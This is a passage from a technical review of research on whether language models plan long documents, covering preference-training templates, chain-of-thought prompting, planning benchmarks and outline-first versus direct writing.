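The main proposal for how models might use these recurring structures comes from *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly.

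The researchers gave each model 80 short prompts, such as a request to explain the main differences between Python and JavaScript, and collected 100 responses to each. They restricted the random choice of tokens more tightly for the base models, so that both kinds of model produced a similar variety of phrases overall. They then lined up the responses with a program that biologists use to find matching stretches of DNA or protein.

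The preference-trained models repeated long phrases in the same order across responses to the same prompt. On average, the most common run of ten words or word-parts appeared in about 60% of the responses to a prompt. Li and colleagues call the repeated passages anchor spans, and their diagrams show those of at least 30 characters that occur at the same point in at least 20% of the aligned responses. The wording between anchor spans varied, and the responses were most alike near the beginning and the end. The base models' responses did not share a structure of this kind.

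The researchers describe the anchors as an "implicit blueprint", like a bullet-point outline embedded in the text. They suggest that the model steers towards a few passages that it can reliably reach and then use to predict what it will write next.

One experiment tested whether preference-trained models plan further ahead. It used linear probes, trained on hidden states from layer 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B, to predict the tokens one, two and three positions beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate for the preference-trained version than for the base version when each processed its own text.

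This isn't good evidence of a longer plan because, as the researchers acknowledge, the preference-trained model's text is easier to predict. They also found that the base model's hidden states predicted the preference-trained model's text better than the reverse, as one would expect if the text itself accounted for much of the difference. Three tokens is also very short compared with the distance between two anchors.

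Preference training could favour a consistent structure because readers, or the models used in their place, rate the resulting texts highly. When Kim and colleagues paired human and model essays with the same main argument, two reward models trained on human preferences favoured the model's essay in every debate that had a winner. In the story experiments of *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a judge preferred versions of a model trained to follow instructions or to reason first over their base model in 92% to 98% of comparisons. These judgements were of whole texts, so they don't show that the order of parts caused the preference.

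### What later work changed

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, followed up the claim that trained models narrow their choices. (Holtzman also worked on the anchor-span paper.) They did not repeat the search for anchor spans. Instead, they measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

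$H$ is the total uncertainty about a response of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$. A branching factor of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Fine-tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The gap could be much larger at the start of a response, and in one case the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2. This supports the finding that fine-tuning narrows what a model writes, and extends it to newer models. But three other results weaken the case that models plan the document in advance.

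The branching factor usually fell as a response got longer. Text seems to become more predictable simply because the model has more of its own writing to draw on. Yang and colleagues first suggest that the model may have "a certain generation plan to follow", but the branching factor also fell when the prompt was a string of random characters, which gives a model nothing to plan. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued.

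A base model's choices also narrowed when a small fine-tuned model supplied a few of the words. Llama 3 70B wrote most of each response, and the smaller model supplied a word when Llama's prediction of the next token was uncertain. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly. The base model apparently already had these predictable ways of continuing, and a few words in the style of an assistant were enough to start one of them, as one would expect of a template.

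Preference training may not be the main cause either. In two of the three training sequences examined on story prompts, the largest drop in branching factor came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training reduced it by another 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% from supervised fine-tuning.

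### Can a template serve as a plan?

There is a reasonable case that it can. Li and colleagues make it with a standard equation from reinforcement learning, which gives the value of a situation $s$ to an agent that has to choose an action $a$:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \left\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right\}$$

For a writer, $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is what to write next. $R$ is the immediate reward, $P$ is the chance that the text then reaches state $s'$, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. If later text were completely random, $P$ would be the same for every action, and looking ahead wouldn't help the writer choose. The more predictable a model's later choices are, the more it can gain by preparing for them now.

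The effect grows with the number of sections. Suppose the introduction to the sea-wall report announces the order of the five sections that follow. If the model moves to the expected section with a probability of 95% each time, it completes the announced order about 77% of the time. At 60%, it would do so only 8% of the time, and the announced order would usually be wrong. This calculation leaves out that announcing the order also helps the model follow it. A model with a predictable structure can safely refer to later sections, for example by writing "as the section on alternatives will explain".

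A model can follow a template and also plan. For example, a model that has learned that policy reports end in a recommendation might represent "recommendation" while it writes the introduction, and word the opening question so that a recommendation can answer it. This would meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for forward and backward planning, even though the order of the sections came from a template. Human writers do much the same when they fill in the standard sections of a scientific paper.

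A recurring skeleton doesn't show that the model planned the document, because a model that improvises could produce the same skeleton by following each section with a likely next one. The anchor spans are especially hard to interpret. They recur across responses to a single prompt, so they could come from a plan for that question or from a habit of answering all such questions in the same way. Comparing the skeletons for many prompts in the same genre would help to distinguish these explanations, since a skeleton shared by every policy report can't reflect a decision about one particular sea wall. The obituaries and debate essays mostly point to habit.

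An order that changes with the argument would be better evidence of planning. Suppose a model writes 100 reports on the sea wall from the same prompt, half supporting the wall and half opposing it, and that most of the opposing reports begin with costs while most of the supporting ones begin with past floods. This could happen because the model chose its verdict first and arranged the sections to suit it, or because it picked its opening at random and the opening then influenced the verdict. A report that starts with nine years of the town's budget, for example, is likely to end by rejecting the wall. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the model's leaning before it wrote the opening.

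## How chain-of-thought prompting changes what a model can plan

Chain-of-thought prompting makes a model write intermediate steps before its answer, which lets it solve problems that it can't solve in its hidden states alone, such as long calculations. The evidence that it also improves planning is more mixed, and most of that evidence comes from puzzles and exam questions rather than documents.

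### Why a written step adds computation

In each round of prediction, information moves only upwards through the layers. A hidden state at layer 20 can affect later tokens through attention, but only from layer 21 upwards, so a result reached in the top layer can't return to the bottom for further work. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can carry out when each depends on the one before, however long the prompt is. Writing a token avoids this limit because the model reads the token in at the bottom layer in the next round.

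Suppose the prompt for the sea-wall report gives the cost of the wall and the town's yearly budget:

1. The model compares the two figures and writes "nine years of the budget".
2. It attends to that phrase and writes "too expensive".
3. It attends to "too expensive" and writes "recommend against the wall and start with costs".

Every token in these steps gets its own pass through all the layers. If the model wrote the report directly, it would have to complete the whole chain before the first word for the opening to reflect it. A capable model could probably manage that here, but a longer chain would run into the depth limit that Xu and colleagues found. Writing the steps out also settles choices. The hidden states over the prompt may support several verdicts at once, but once the model has written "recommend against", every later token can attend to that verdict.

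In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer can be much smaller if it writes out its working when evaluating arithmetic expressions or solving systems of linear equations. Five layers are then enough, with a size that doesn't grow with the problem. To answer at once, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, given a widely accepted assumption in complexity theory.

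Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a more general result:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$$

Here $n$ is the length of the input. The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The right side is the set that some transformer can solve after writing $t(n)$ intermediate tokens. The transformer can therefore simulate one step of the machine with each token it writes.

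A transformer gains little from chain of thought if the number of tokens it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can track any system that moves between a fixed set of states, such as five cups that someone keeps swapping. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps in the same small class of problems, while transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

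These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a prompt makes a model use them. They also apply less directly to documents than to arithmetic, because a model that writes a document without a plan still runs a forward pass for every token. A written plan changes when the model does the work. The model can reach a verdict in the outline and use it in the opening sentence, rather than first reaching it in the tenth paragraph, when it can't go back and change the introduction.

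### From worked examples to one sentence

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the method widely known in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its working before the answer. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. Their solution multiplies to find the number of balls in the cans, then adds the original five to get 11, whereas an ordinary example would give only the answer. Including the working raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. There was little or no gain on single-step problems. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

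Wei and colleagues also tried three variations to find out why the method worked:

- Writing only an equation before the answer helped little on GSM8K, although it did help on problems with one or two steps.
- Writing a row of dots, one for each character of the equation, made almost no difference.
- Writing the reasoning after the answer made almost no difference either.

The last result is expected from how attention works, since the answer can't draw on text that comes after it. The result with dots suggests that extra passes don't help unless the tokens contain something useful. But a row of dots is usually shorter than a full explanation, and the models weren't trained to use dots for computation, so this test doesn't show how much the extra passes contribute.

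In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the worked examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". With one of OpenAI's models, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of maths problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples raised accuracy further, to 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. The sentence did not consistently improve accuracy on two sets of commonsense questions.

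### Does the prompt elicit an ability or supply one?

A five-word sentence can't teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to write useful steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) looked for such steps without telling the models to reason. They started an answer from each of the ten most probable first tokens, instead of only the top one, and had the model continue each answer by always choosing the most probable next token.

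One problem is to find the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, when every second glass costs 60% of that price. When PaLM 2 Large started with the most probable first token, it immediately gave "$60.00", which is wrong. Starting with the tenth most probable token instead, it wrote "We can calculate the price", followed by a calculation and the correct answer of $64.

The model was also more certain of its answer after writing out the steps. Wang and Zhou measured certainty by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer. The gap was 0.03 for the wrong answer and 0.99 for the right one. Choosing the continuation with the largest gap raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2% without any change to the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised it further, to 75.1%.

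For problems like these, the prompt mostly makes an existing way of answering more likely. The effect was much weaker on tasks that need more steps. When the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after two possible flips, the method raised accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four possible flips, accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%, close to guessing. Wang and Zhou report that correct chains became hard to find once a solution took three or more steps. On these artificial tasks, the model seemed to learn a procedure from worked examples and mostly copied it.

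Later experiments with star graphs also suggest that a model may need to learn the procedure. Xu and colleagues got models past the depth limit with only 20 training updates on written examples that traced the path backwards from the goal. They then used a training method that gradually moves written steps into the hidden states. The small transformer could then solve two-armed graphs of depth six without writing anything, twice the depth it had reached on its own. Written steps can therefore help a model learn a plan that it later carries out internally, though the method didn't work as well on more complex graphs.

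*CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) argues that chain-of-thought prompting only makes a model imitate the form of reasoning in its training data. The argument is theoretical and compatible with the account above. Even if a model writes "5 + 6 = 11" by imitation, the 11 is then in the text, and the model can use it when generating later tokens.

A chain-of-thought prompt can make a familiar style of answer more likely, and the resulting text allows longer chains of computation than the model's layers alone. But a general instruction like "think step by step" doesn't supply a method the model hasn't learned. Training data contains many outlines, so models probably need little teaching to write one, though they may not be able to identify which outline suits a particular argument.

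### Where written steps help

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

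They then separated planning from execution. For a maths problem, the plan was a short Python program that set out the calculation. After writing it, the model either answered immediately, worked through the program step by step, or had a Python interpreter run it. In many cases, answering immediately after writing the program brought only a small part of the gain. Working through the program brought more, and using the interpreter usually worked best. Most of the benefit therefore came from carrying out the plan.

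A plan in this sense translates the problem into formal terms and doesn't involve choosing between courses of action. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested a more familiar kind of planning with Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving blocks one at a time into a target arrangement. In their simplest version, all the blocks start unstacked and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the stated order. The table shows accuracy on 261 such problems.

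| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 4% | 19% | 10% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5% | 21% | 10% |
| Examples that justify each action, in a format that suits any planning puzzle | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| Examples that take all stacks apart and rebuild them | 51% | 37% | 37% |
| Examples that build one stack from the table | 59% | 41% | 25% |

The general instruction hardly helped. Examples with a procedure for Blocksworld helped a good deal, but accuracy fell quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, which had at most three blocks. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns rather than learning the procedure, and that only very specific prompts work. The table supports the first claim better than the second, because the prompt that teaches the model to take everything apart applies to any Blocksworld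 problem and worked best for Claude.

In a related test with arithmetic expressions, the models got every single-digit operation right on its own but still failed on long expressions, so simple errors building up over a long solution may not explain the failure on larger problems. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that small transformers trained on many examples with written steps could solve longer problems than those they had trained on. A few examples in a prompt may not be enough to teach a procedure.

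All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) raises a more general objection, arguing that chain-of-thought encourages a single line of steps, while many planning problems require a solver to explore several paths and back out of dead ends.

### Two planning abilities

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether planning is a single ability. They gave open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions about planning puzzles, covering eight tasks. Some tasks concern a single move, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others concern every possible series of actions, such as whether any series could make a fact true.

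The researchers borrowed a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates a test-taker's abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had two abilities:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the language model's abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's difficulties, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 90% and 20%, the model answers correctly 18% of the time, and raising the first to 100% would increase this only to 20%.

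Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which means following the effects of individual actions, from structural enumeration, which means working out what is reachable across the whole puzzle. They estimate that written reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer on operational questions by about six, compared with answering directly. It brought no gain on structural questions, where the estimated odds fell slightly. Larger models also improved almost entirely on operational reasoning. Giving the model a scratchpad for recording dead ends didn't help with structural enumeration either.

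This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps mainly help with execution. It also changes how to interpret the Blocksworld results. Building a stack in a stated order is mostly operational, and that ability improved with scale and written reasoning in the newer models. Surveying the possibilities seems to be harder, and Stechly and colleagues' simplest puzzles hardly required it.

Probing a model's hidden states gives some evidence on whether a better prompt could bring out the missing ability. Huang and colleagues trained probes on several Qwen models to judge whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own written judgements were right 50% of the time. On questions about the effect of an action, the probes reached 88%, so a prompt might bring out information already in the hidden states. On two of the three structural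 tasks, the probes reached only about 58%. The researchers suggest that the models may largely lack the ability these tasks require rather than fail to express it, although a linear probe could miss information that is present.

In another experiment, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was given a complete list of the states that a puzzle could reach. Its accuracy at judging whether a fact could become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to generate the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the puzzle wrongly. The supplied list helped little on the other two structural tasks, so not having the list explains only part of the difficulty.

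The comparison also changed more than the prompt. The chain-of-thought condition used examples with worked steps instead of only answers, and it turned on thinking mode, which was off in the direct condition. The gain may therefore come largely from the models' training to reason. Huang and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which may be better at structural enumeration.

### "Think step by step" is not a request for an outline

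A report lacks the clear boundary between working and answer that a maths problem has. If a user asks for a report on a sea wall and adds "think step by step", the model might draft an outline, or it might start the report and treat each paragraph as a step. The instruction is a request for intermediate text and doesn't specify which sections to include or in what order.

Asking a model for an outline makes it name the parts of the document and put them in order before it writes any of them. The outline may still be a template. Asking for the verdict and the main reasons before the list of sections may produce a plan that suits the argument better, because the model can base the order of the sections on them.

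Success at planning actions does not necessarily carry over to planning a report. In Blocksworld, a block can move only if nothing is on top of it, one illegal move ruins the plan, and a program can check every step. Few sections of a report have such strict requirements. Planning a report also takes less calculation, since each move in Blocksworld changes the state from which the next one starts, while an ordinary report may need only a few inferences that depend on earlier ones. The extra serial computation that makes written steps so useful in arithmetic may therefore matter less for a report.

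For the same reasons, a model that fails at Blocksworld may still organise a report well, often by using its usual template. But the model can't get from the template which points this report needs and how each one affects the others. Judging that partly resembles structural enumeration, since both require considering the whole rather than the next step, but no one appears to have tested whether models that do one well also do the other well.

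One test by Sprague and colleagues comes closer to document writing. They used BiGGen Bench, a set of tasks with free-form answers, told models to plan each response before giving it, and had GPT-4o mini grade only the response. The number of responses scoring at least 4 out of 5 rose only slightly. But the grade covered the response as a whole, so a better order of parts might not have changed it, and many of the tasks called for reasoning rather than a long text.

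## Asking for an outline first, compared with writing directly

In outline-first prompting, a model writes an outline and then writes the document from it. In many experiments, this produced longer documents that covered more of the topic. The evidence that it improves overall quality is mixed, and few experimenters have measured structure separately. The documents written from outlines also usually had other advantages, such as more calls to the model or a separate length target for each section.

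### Early planning systems

In 2019, Yao and colleagues introduced Plan-and-Write, a story generator that separated planning from writing. Systems of that period mostly wrote stories of about five sentences, according to Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), whose system *Re3* wrote stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. Re3 prompted GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) for a setting, characters and a three-point outline, and then for four passages on each point. The prompt for each passage could hold only about 800 tokens, so a program assembled it from the relevant parts of the plan, a summary of recent events and the latest text.

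Human judges found the plot coherent in 60.0% of the stories that Re3 planned and then wrote from 100 premises, compared with 45.7% of those GPT-3 wrote without a plan. They found 64.0% of Re3's stories relevant to the premise, compared with 44.0% of the unplanned ones. But Re3 also chose the best of several candidate passages and corrected contradictions about the characters, which the direct version did not. The direct version's prompt held only the latest 768 tokens, so the premise had probably dropped out of the prompt well before the end of the story.

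*DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) used a more detailed outline than Re3 and a controller that kept each passage close to its part of the outline. Human judges rated its plots coherent more often than Re3's, by 22.5 percentage points. Because Re3 also plans, this supports using detailed outlines with tighter control, but it doesn't show how planning compares with writing directly.

Newer models can process far more text at once and no longer need a plan just to keep the premise in context, so these early gains may not carry over to them.

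### One report, three prompts

Suppose the request for the 3,000-word sea-wall report comes with figures on costs and past floods. The table shows what might be in the model's context when it starts the report's first sentence with thinking mode off.

| Added to the request | Context before the first sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The request and the figures |
| "Let's think step by step" | The request, the figures and perhaps some reasoning: "The wall costs nine years of the budget. Most flood damage is at the pumping station. Moving the station would be cheaper." |
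| "First write an outline with the main point and length of each section, then write the report" | The request, the figures and an outline: "Verdict: don't raise the wall. 1. Cost: nine years of the budget (900 words). 2. Past floods: most damage is at the pumping station (600). 3. Moving the station (900). 4. Recommendation (600)." |

Only the third prompt has the model list the sections in order, with a length for each, and the model can then attend to that list as it writes.

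Asking for an outline first changes several things at once. If the report is better, it could be because the model chose better topics, put them in a better order, gave each a more suitable length, or did more computation before starting. Requesting each section in a separate call may also help. To test whether the order of topics matters, researchers would have to keep the source material, number of calls and final length the same.

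### Length

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval*, compared direct and plan-based writing in nine models, including GPT-4o and open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The task was to recreate research papers with an average length of about 4,750 words. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the nine models, acted as the judge. These are the average scores out of 100 across the models:

| Measure | Direct | Plan-based |
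|---|---|---|
| Reaching the requested length | 27 | 88 |
| Following the plan | 79 | 82 |
| Avoiding repetition | 69 | 66 |
| Overall (average of the three) | 58 | 79 |

Almost all of the overall gain comes from length. The researchers conclude that direct writing is more repetitive, but on average it scored slightly better for avoiding repetition. The repetition scores are also hard to compare because a short text has less room for repetition. The two models that wrote the longest direct texts had by far the lowest scores for avoiding repetition.

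The direct-writing condition in this experiment also used a plan. Qwen2.5 72B summarized every section of the original human-written paper, and both conditions received these summaries. In the direct condition, the model wrote the whole paper at once. In the plan-based condition, it wrote one section per call, with a length target and the earlier sections in its context. The experiment therefore shows that models write more when a program requests one section at a time, but it does not test whether making a plan helps.

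*Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025), which is unrelated to the 2019 system of the same name, tested whether planning within a single call helps a model reach an exact length. Six models summarised a letter to Amazon's shareholders at target lengths from 20 to 5,000 words, using two plain prompts and two planning prompts. One planning prompt told the model to number every word of a draft and then rewrite the draft as a paragraph. The other told it to outline the main information, expand it and count the words.

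For four of the six models, the best planning prompt was more accurate than the best plain prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average error fell from 14.1% to 8.8%. Llama 3.1 70B did best with a plain prompt, with an error of 2.7%. A model judge also scored summaries from the word-numbering prompt higher for relevance than those from the better plain prompt (0.87 compared with 0.71), and slightly higher for completeness.

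On stories about a boy who finds a magical book, the plain prompt produced more accurate lengths for five of the six models. In the worst case, planning raised the average length error from 20% to 84%. Akinfaderin and colleagues suggest that planning suits summaries better than creative writing. But differences between the prompts may explain part of the difference between the two tasks. Numbering every word produced three of the four wins on summaries, and the story prompt required an outline and proportional development but no numbering. Even on summaries, the outline prompt beat the better plain prompt for only one model. The story results measure only length, so they don't show that the planned stories were worse in other ways.

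### Coverage

*Zooming in on Zero-Shot Intent-Guided and Grounded Document Generation using LLMs* (Ramu, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest comparison of direct and outline-first prompts. Eight models wrote versions of 1,000 Wikipedia sections, whose originals averaged about 360 words. Both prompts supplied the section title, the same 150 sentences from reference articles and the same length limits. The outline-first prompt also told the model to list the topics before writing the section, all in one call, so it used more tokens.

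The baseline prompt is just a request for the section, with no instruction to think step by step, although the researchers call it "zero-shot chain-of-thought". The experiment therefore compares outlining first with writing directly.

The study measured how many words each text shared with the original Wikipedia section. Recall is the share of the original's words that appear in the new text, and precision is the share of the new text's words that appear in the original. Planning improved recall much more than precision. For GPT-4, recall rose from 35.3% to 41.5%, and precision from 50.5% to 51.4%.

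For example, when the model wrote a section on the symbols of Virginia directly, it described the state bird, flower, drink, fish and seal, but left out the nicknames and songs that the original covered. When it planned first, it listed the seal, motto, flag, nicknames, songs and animals, and then wrote about all of them.

The planned texts also seem to have been longer, even though both versions had the same limits. Dividing recall by precision cancels the number of shared words and leaves the ratio of the two lengths:

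$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{shared words} / \text{original length}}{\text{shared words} / \text{new length}} = \frac{\text{new length}}{\text{original length}}$$

Applied to the average scores, this gives a rough estimate of each version's length relative to the original.

| Model | F1, direct | F1, planned | Estimated length, direct | Estimated length, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
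| GPT-4 | 41.5 | 45.9 | 70% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43.8 | 48.2 | 71% | 81% |
| Llama 2 70B | 28.9 | 38.7 | 71% | 112% |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.4 | 35.7 | 68% | 114% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.5 | 24.2 | 57% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 35.4 | 66% | 113% |

The prompts set a target length of 80% to 120% of the original, so the direct versions were probably too short on average. Longer texts tend to share more words with the original, which may account for much of the gain in coverage. But precision did not fall, so the models weren't just adding irrelevant words.

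Ramu and colleagues report that smaller models gain more from outlining first. Mistral 7B gained more than GPT-4, but Llama 2 70B gained more than Llama 2 7B. A model may need a certain level of ability to use its own outline well, while the strongest models have less to gain because they already cover more topics when writing directly.

Three human raters compared 20 pairs of texts from a GPT model, each with one planned text and one written directly. They favoured the planned text for coverage in 90% of cases and judged it better formed in 80%. Agreement between the raters was low (0.28 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect), and they may also have favoured the planned text for its length.

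### General quality

*Plan Before You Write*, a 2025 conference paper by Google researchers Lewenberg, Sheftel and Karov, reports the strongest result in favour of planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote stories from 50 prompts, either directly or in 13 steps. The steps included planning elements such as the hero's desires, a plot twist and the climax, and revising the plan before writing the story. An automated rater answered 42 yes-or-no questions about each story.

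| Method | Share of favourable answers |
|---|---|
| Direct writing | 21.6% |
| Short plan | 38.2% |
| Direct writing after training on 500 planned stories | 45.7% |
| Full 13-step plan | 54.0% |

The rater's questions give planning an advantage. The researchers chose questions that separated stories by people from tedious stories that a model had written directly, so they partly measure how little a story resembles direct model writing. Many also concern elements that the plan told the model to develop, such as the climax.

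The human ratings don't have this problem. In 35 comparisons by 13 raters, the fully planned story won 24 times and the direct one 8 times, with no clear choice in the other three. This is good evidence that the whole procedure produced more appealing stories, although the sample is small and some of the planned stories seemed less plausible. It doesn't show how much the order of events contributed, because planning also used many more model calls and gave the model several chances to revise its ideas.

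After training on planned stories, the model did better without writing a plan (third row of the table) than the original model did with a short one. It may have learned to plan implicitly, in its hidden states, or learned a template with a twist and a climax in the usual places.

Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, tested a newer model and found no consistent advantage to asking for an outline first. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote texts using seven methods, including all three kinds of prompt in the sea-wall example. It then scored the texts out of 10 on two sets of criteria, one for stories and one for writing in general.

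| Method | Calls | Story criteria | General criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter (outline) | 4–5 | 6.50 | 6.61 |
| Direct | 1 | 6.07 | 6.70 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 1 | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| StoryWriter (outline) | 3–5 | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| CogWriter (outline) | 2 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| DOME (outline) | 1 or more | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| Write, then revise | 2 | 5.50 | 6.06 |

Direct writing beat three of the four outline methods on both sets of criteria. It also scored higher than the step-by-step prompt, so a general instruction to reason did not appear to help. But each average comes from only nine scores, which typically varied by one to two points within a method, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

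The experiment may have hidden a benefit of outlining in two other ways. Every method received an existing text to work from, so even the direct version had a source for its plot and order. Song also simplified several of the outline systems, for example by turning off SuperWriter's final revision stage. But SuperWriter's lead may partly reflect length, since its single chapters averaged about 6,600 characters, compared with 2,400 for direct writing. On whole books of ten chapters, direct writing scored higher on the story criteria, at 6.22 compared with 5.89.

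### Contradictions in long stories

An outline might also keep a long text consistent by giving the model a fixed record of what happens. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared direct writing with DOME, which updates its outline as it writes and keeps a memory of earlier events. Three models wrote 20 stories at each of three minimum lengths. OpenAI's o4-mini then checked the stories for contradictions in plot, characters, facts and style. The table shows average errors per 10,000 words, first for direct writing and then for DOME.

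| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 → 0.85 | 0.41 → 0.47 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.36 | 0.66 → 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.00 → 0.13 | 0.25 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.04 |

DOME did better in four cases, worse in four and about the same in one. These differences come from very few errors. The largest relative increase, for Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, was from roughly one error across the 20 stories written directly to roughly six across the 20 planned ones.

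In a sample of five story prompts, direct writing with Qwen3.5-Plus used twice as many tokens as DOME, although it took fewer calls per story (27, compared with about 32). With the other two models, DOME used about 40% more tokens than direct writing.

Li and colleagues suggest that outlines help weaker models but can interfere with stronger ones, because the stronger ones already plan implicitly. They did not test for implicit planning, and their results fit this explanation poorly. GPT-5.4-nano made fewer errors than the other models when writing directly, yet DOME still reduced its errors at both longer lengths.

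An outline can also do harm in simpler ways. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) points out that early mistakes can carry over into later steps, and that a rigid outline makes revision harder. If the sea-wall outline understates the cost of moving the pumping station, the model may base its whole recommendation on the wrong figure. A model writing directly can make the same mistake, but it hasn't already written a plan for later sections that depend on that figure.

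The researchers' own system, ConWriter, made fewer errors than direct writing in eight of the nine cases and tied in the other. It plans each scene, checks the draft against a record of the story and repairs sentences that conflict with that record. In the five-prompt sample, it used 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct writing. Removing the checks or the record made its results much worse, so the outline alone can't account for its success.

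### What model judges can miss

Most of these experiments used a language model as the judge. In tests on chatbot answers, such judges have agreed with people more than 80% of the time. But Song lists three known biases: the judges tend to favour longer texts, texts in a particular position when they compare two, and texts written by the same model that is judging.

If judges prefer longer texts, they will usually overstate the benefit of an outline, because planned texts tend to be longer. Setting the same length limits for both versions doesn't fully solve this, as the Wikipedia sections show. A preference for whichever text comes first or second can help or hurt the planned text, depending on the order. Judging each pair in both orders reveals this bias.

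It is harder to predict the effect of self-preference, a model judge's bias toward its own writing. If the same model wrote both texts, the bias may largely cancel out. But if the judge favours text that resembles its usual writing, and the outline led the model away from its habits, the direct version may score too highly even when the outlined version's order suits the argument better.

The scoring criteria matter as much as the judge. Ramu and colleagues report higher "structure" scores with planning, but they asked the judge to assess coverage, fluency and style, not the order of the topics. A planned text could therefore get a higher structure score just by covering more. A better order might also barely change a general quality score, as with the BiGGen Bench grades.

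Wu and colleagues checked their judge by replacing random sections of a paper with sections from other texts. The consistency score fell from 84 to 82 when they replaced 10% of the sections, and to 57 when they replaced half. The judge could detect sections that didn't belong, at least when there were many of them. A better test for document structure would be to shuffle a report's own sections. If the score hardly changed, the judge couldn't show whether an outline had improved the order.

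## Models trained to think before they write

The leading models now use thinking mode by default, so they may write an outline even when the user asks only for the document. In experiments, thinking helps models most with reaching the requested length in long texts. Judges usually rate the writing itself only slightly higher than without thinking.

### A plan without a planning prompt

A thinking model given a plain request for the sea-wall report might start its reasoning trace with "They want 3,000 words and a clear recommendation. The wall costs nine years of the budget, so cost is the main argument." It might then list four sections and revise the list because the alternatives come too late. It can discard a plan or even a whole draft in the trace before it starts the report.

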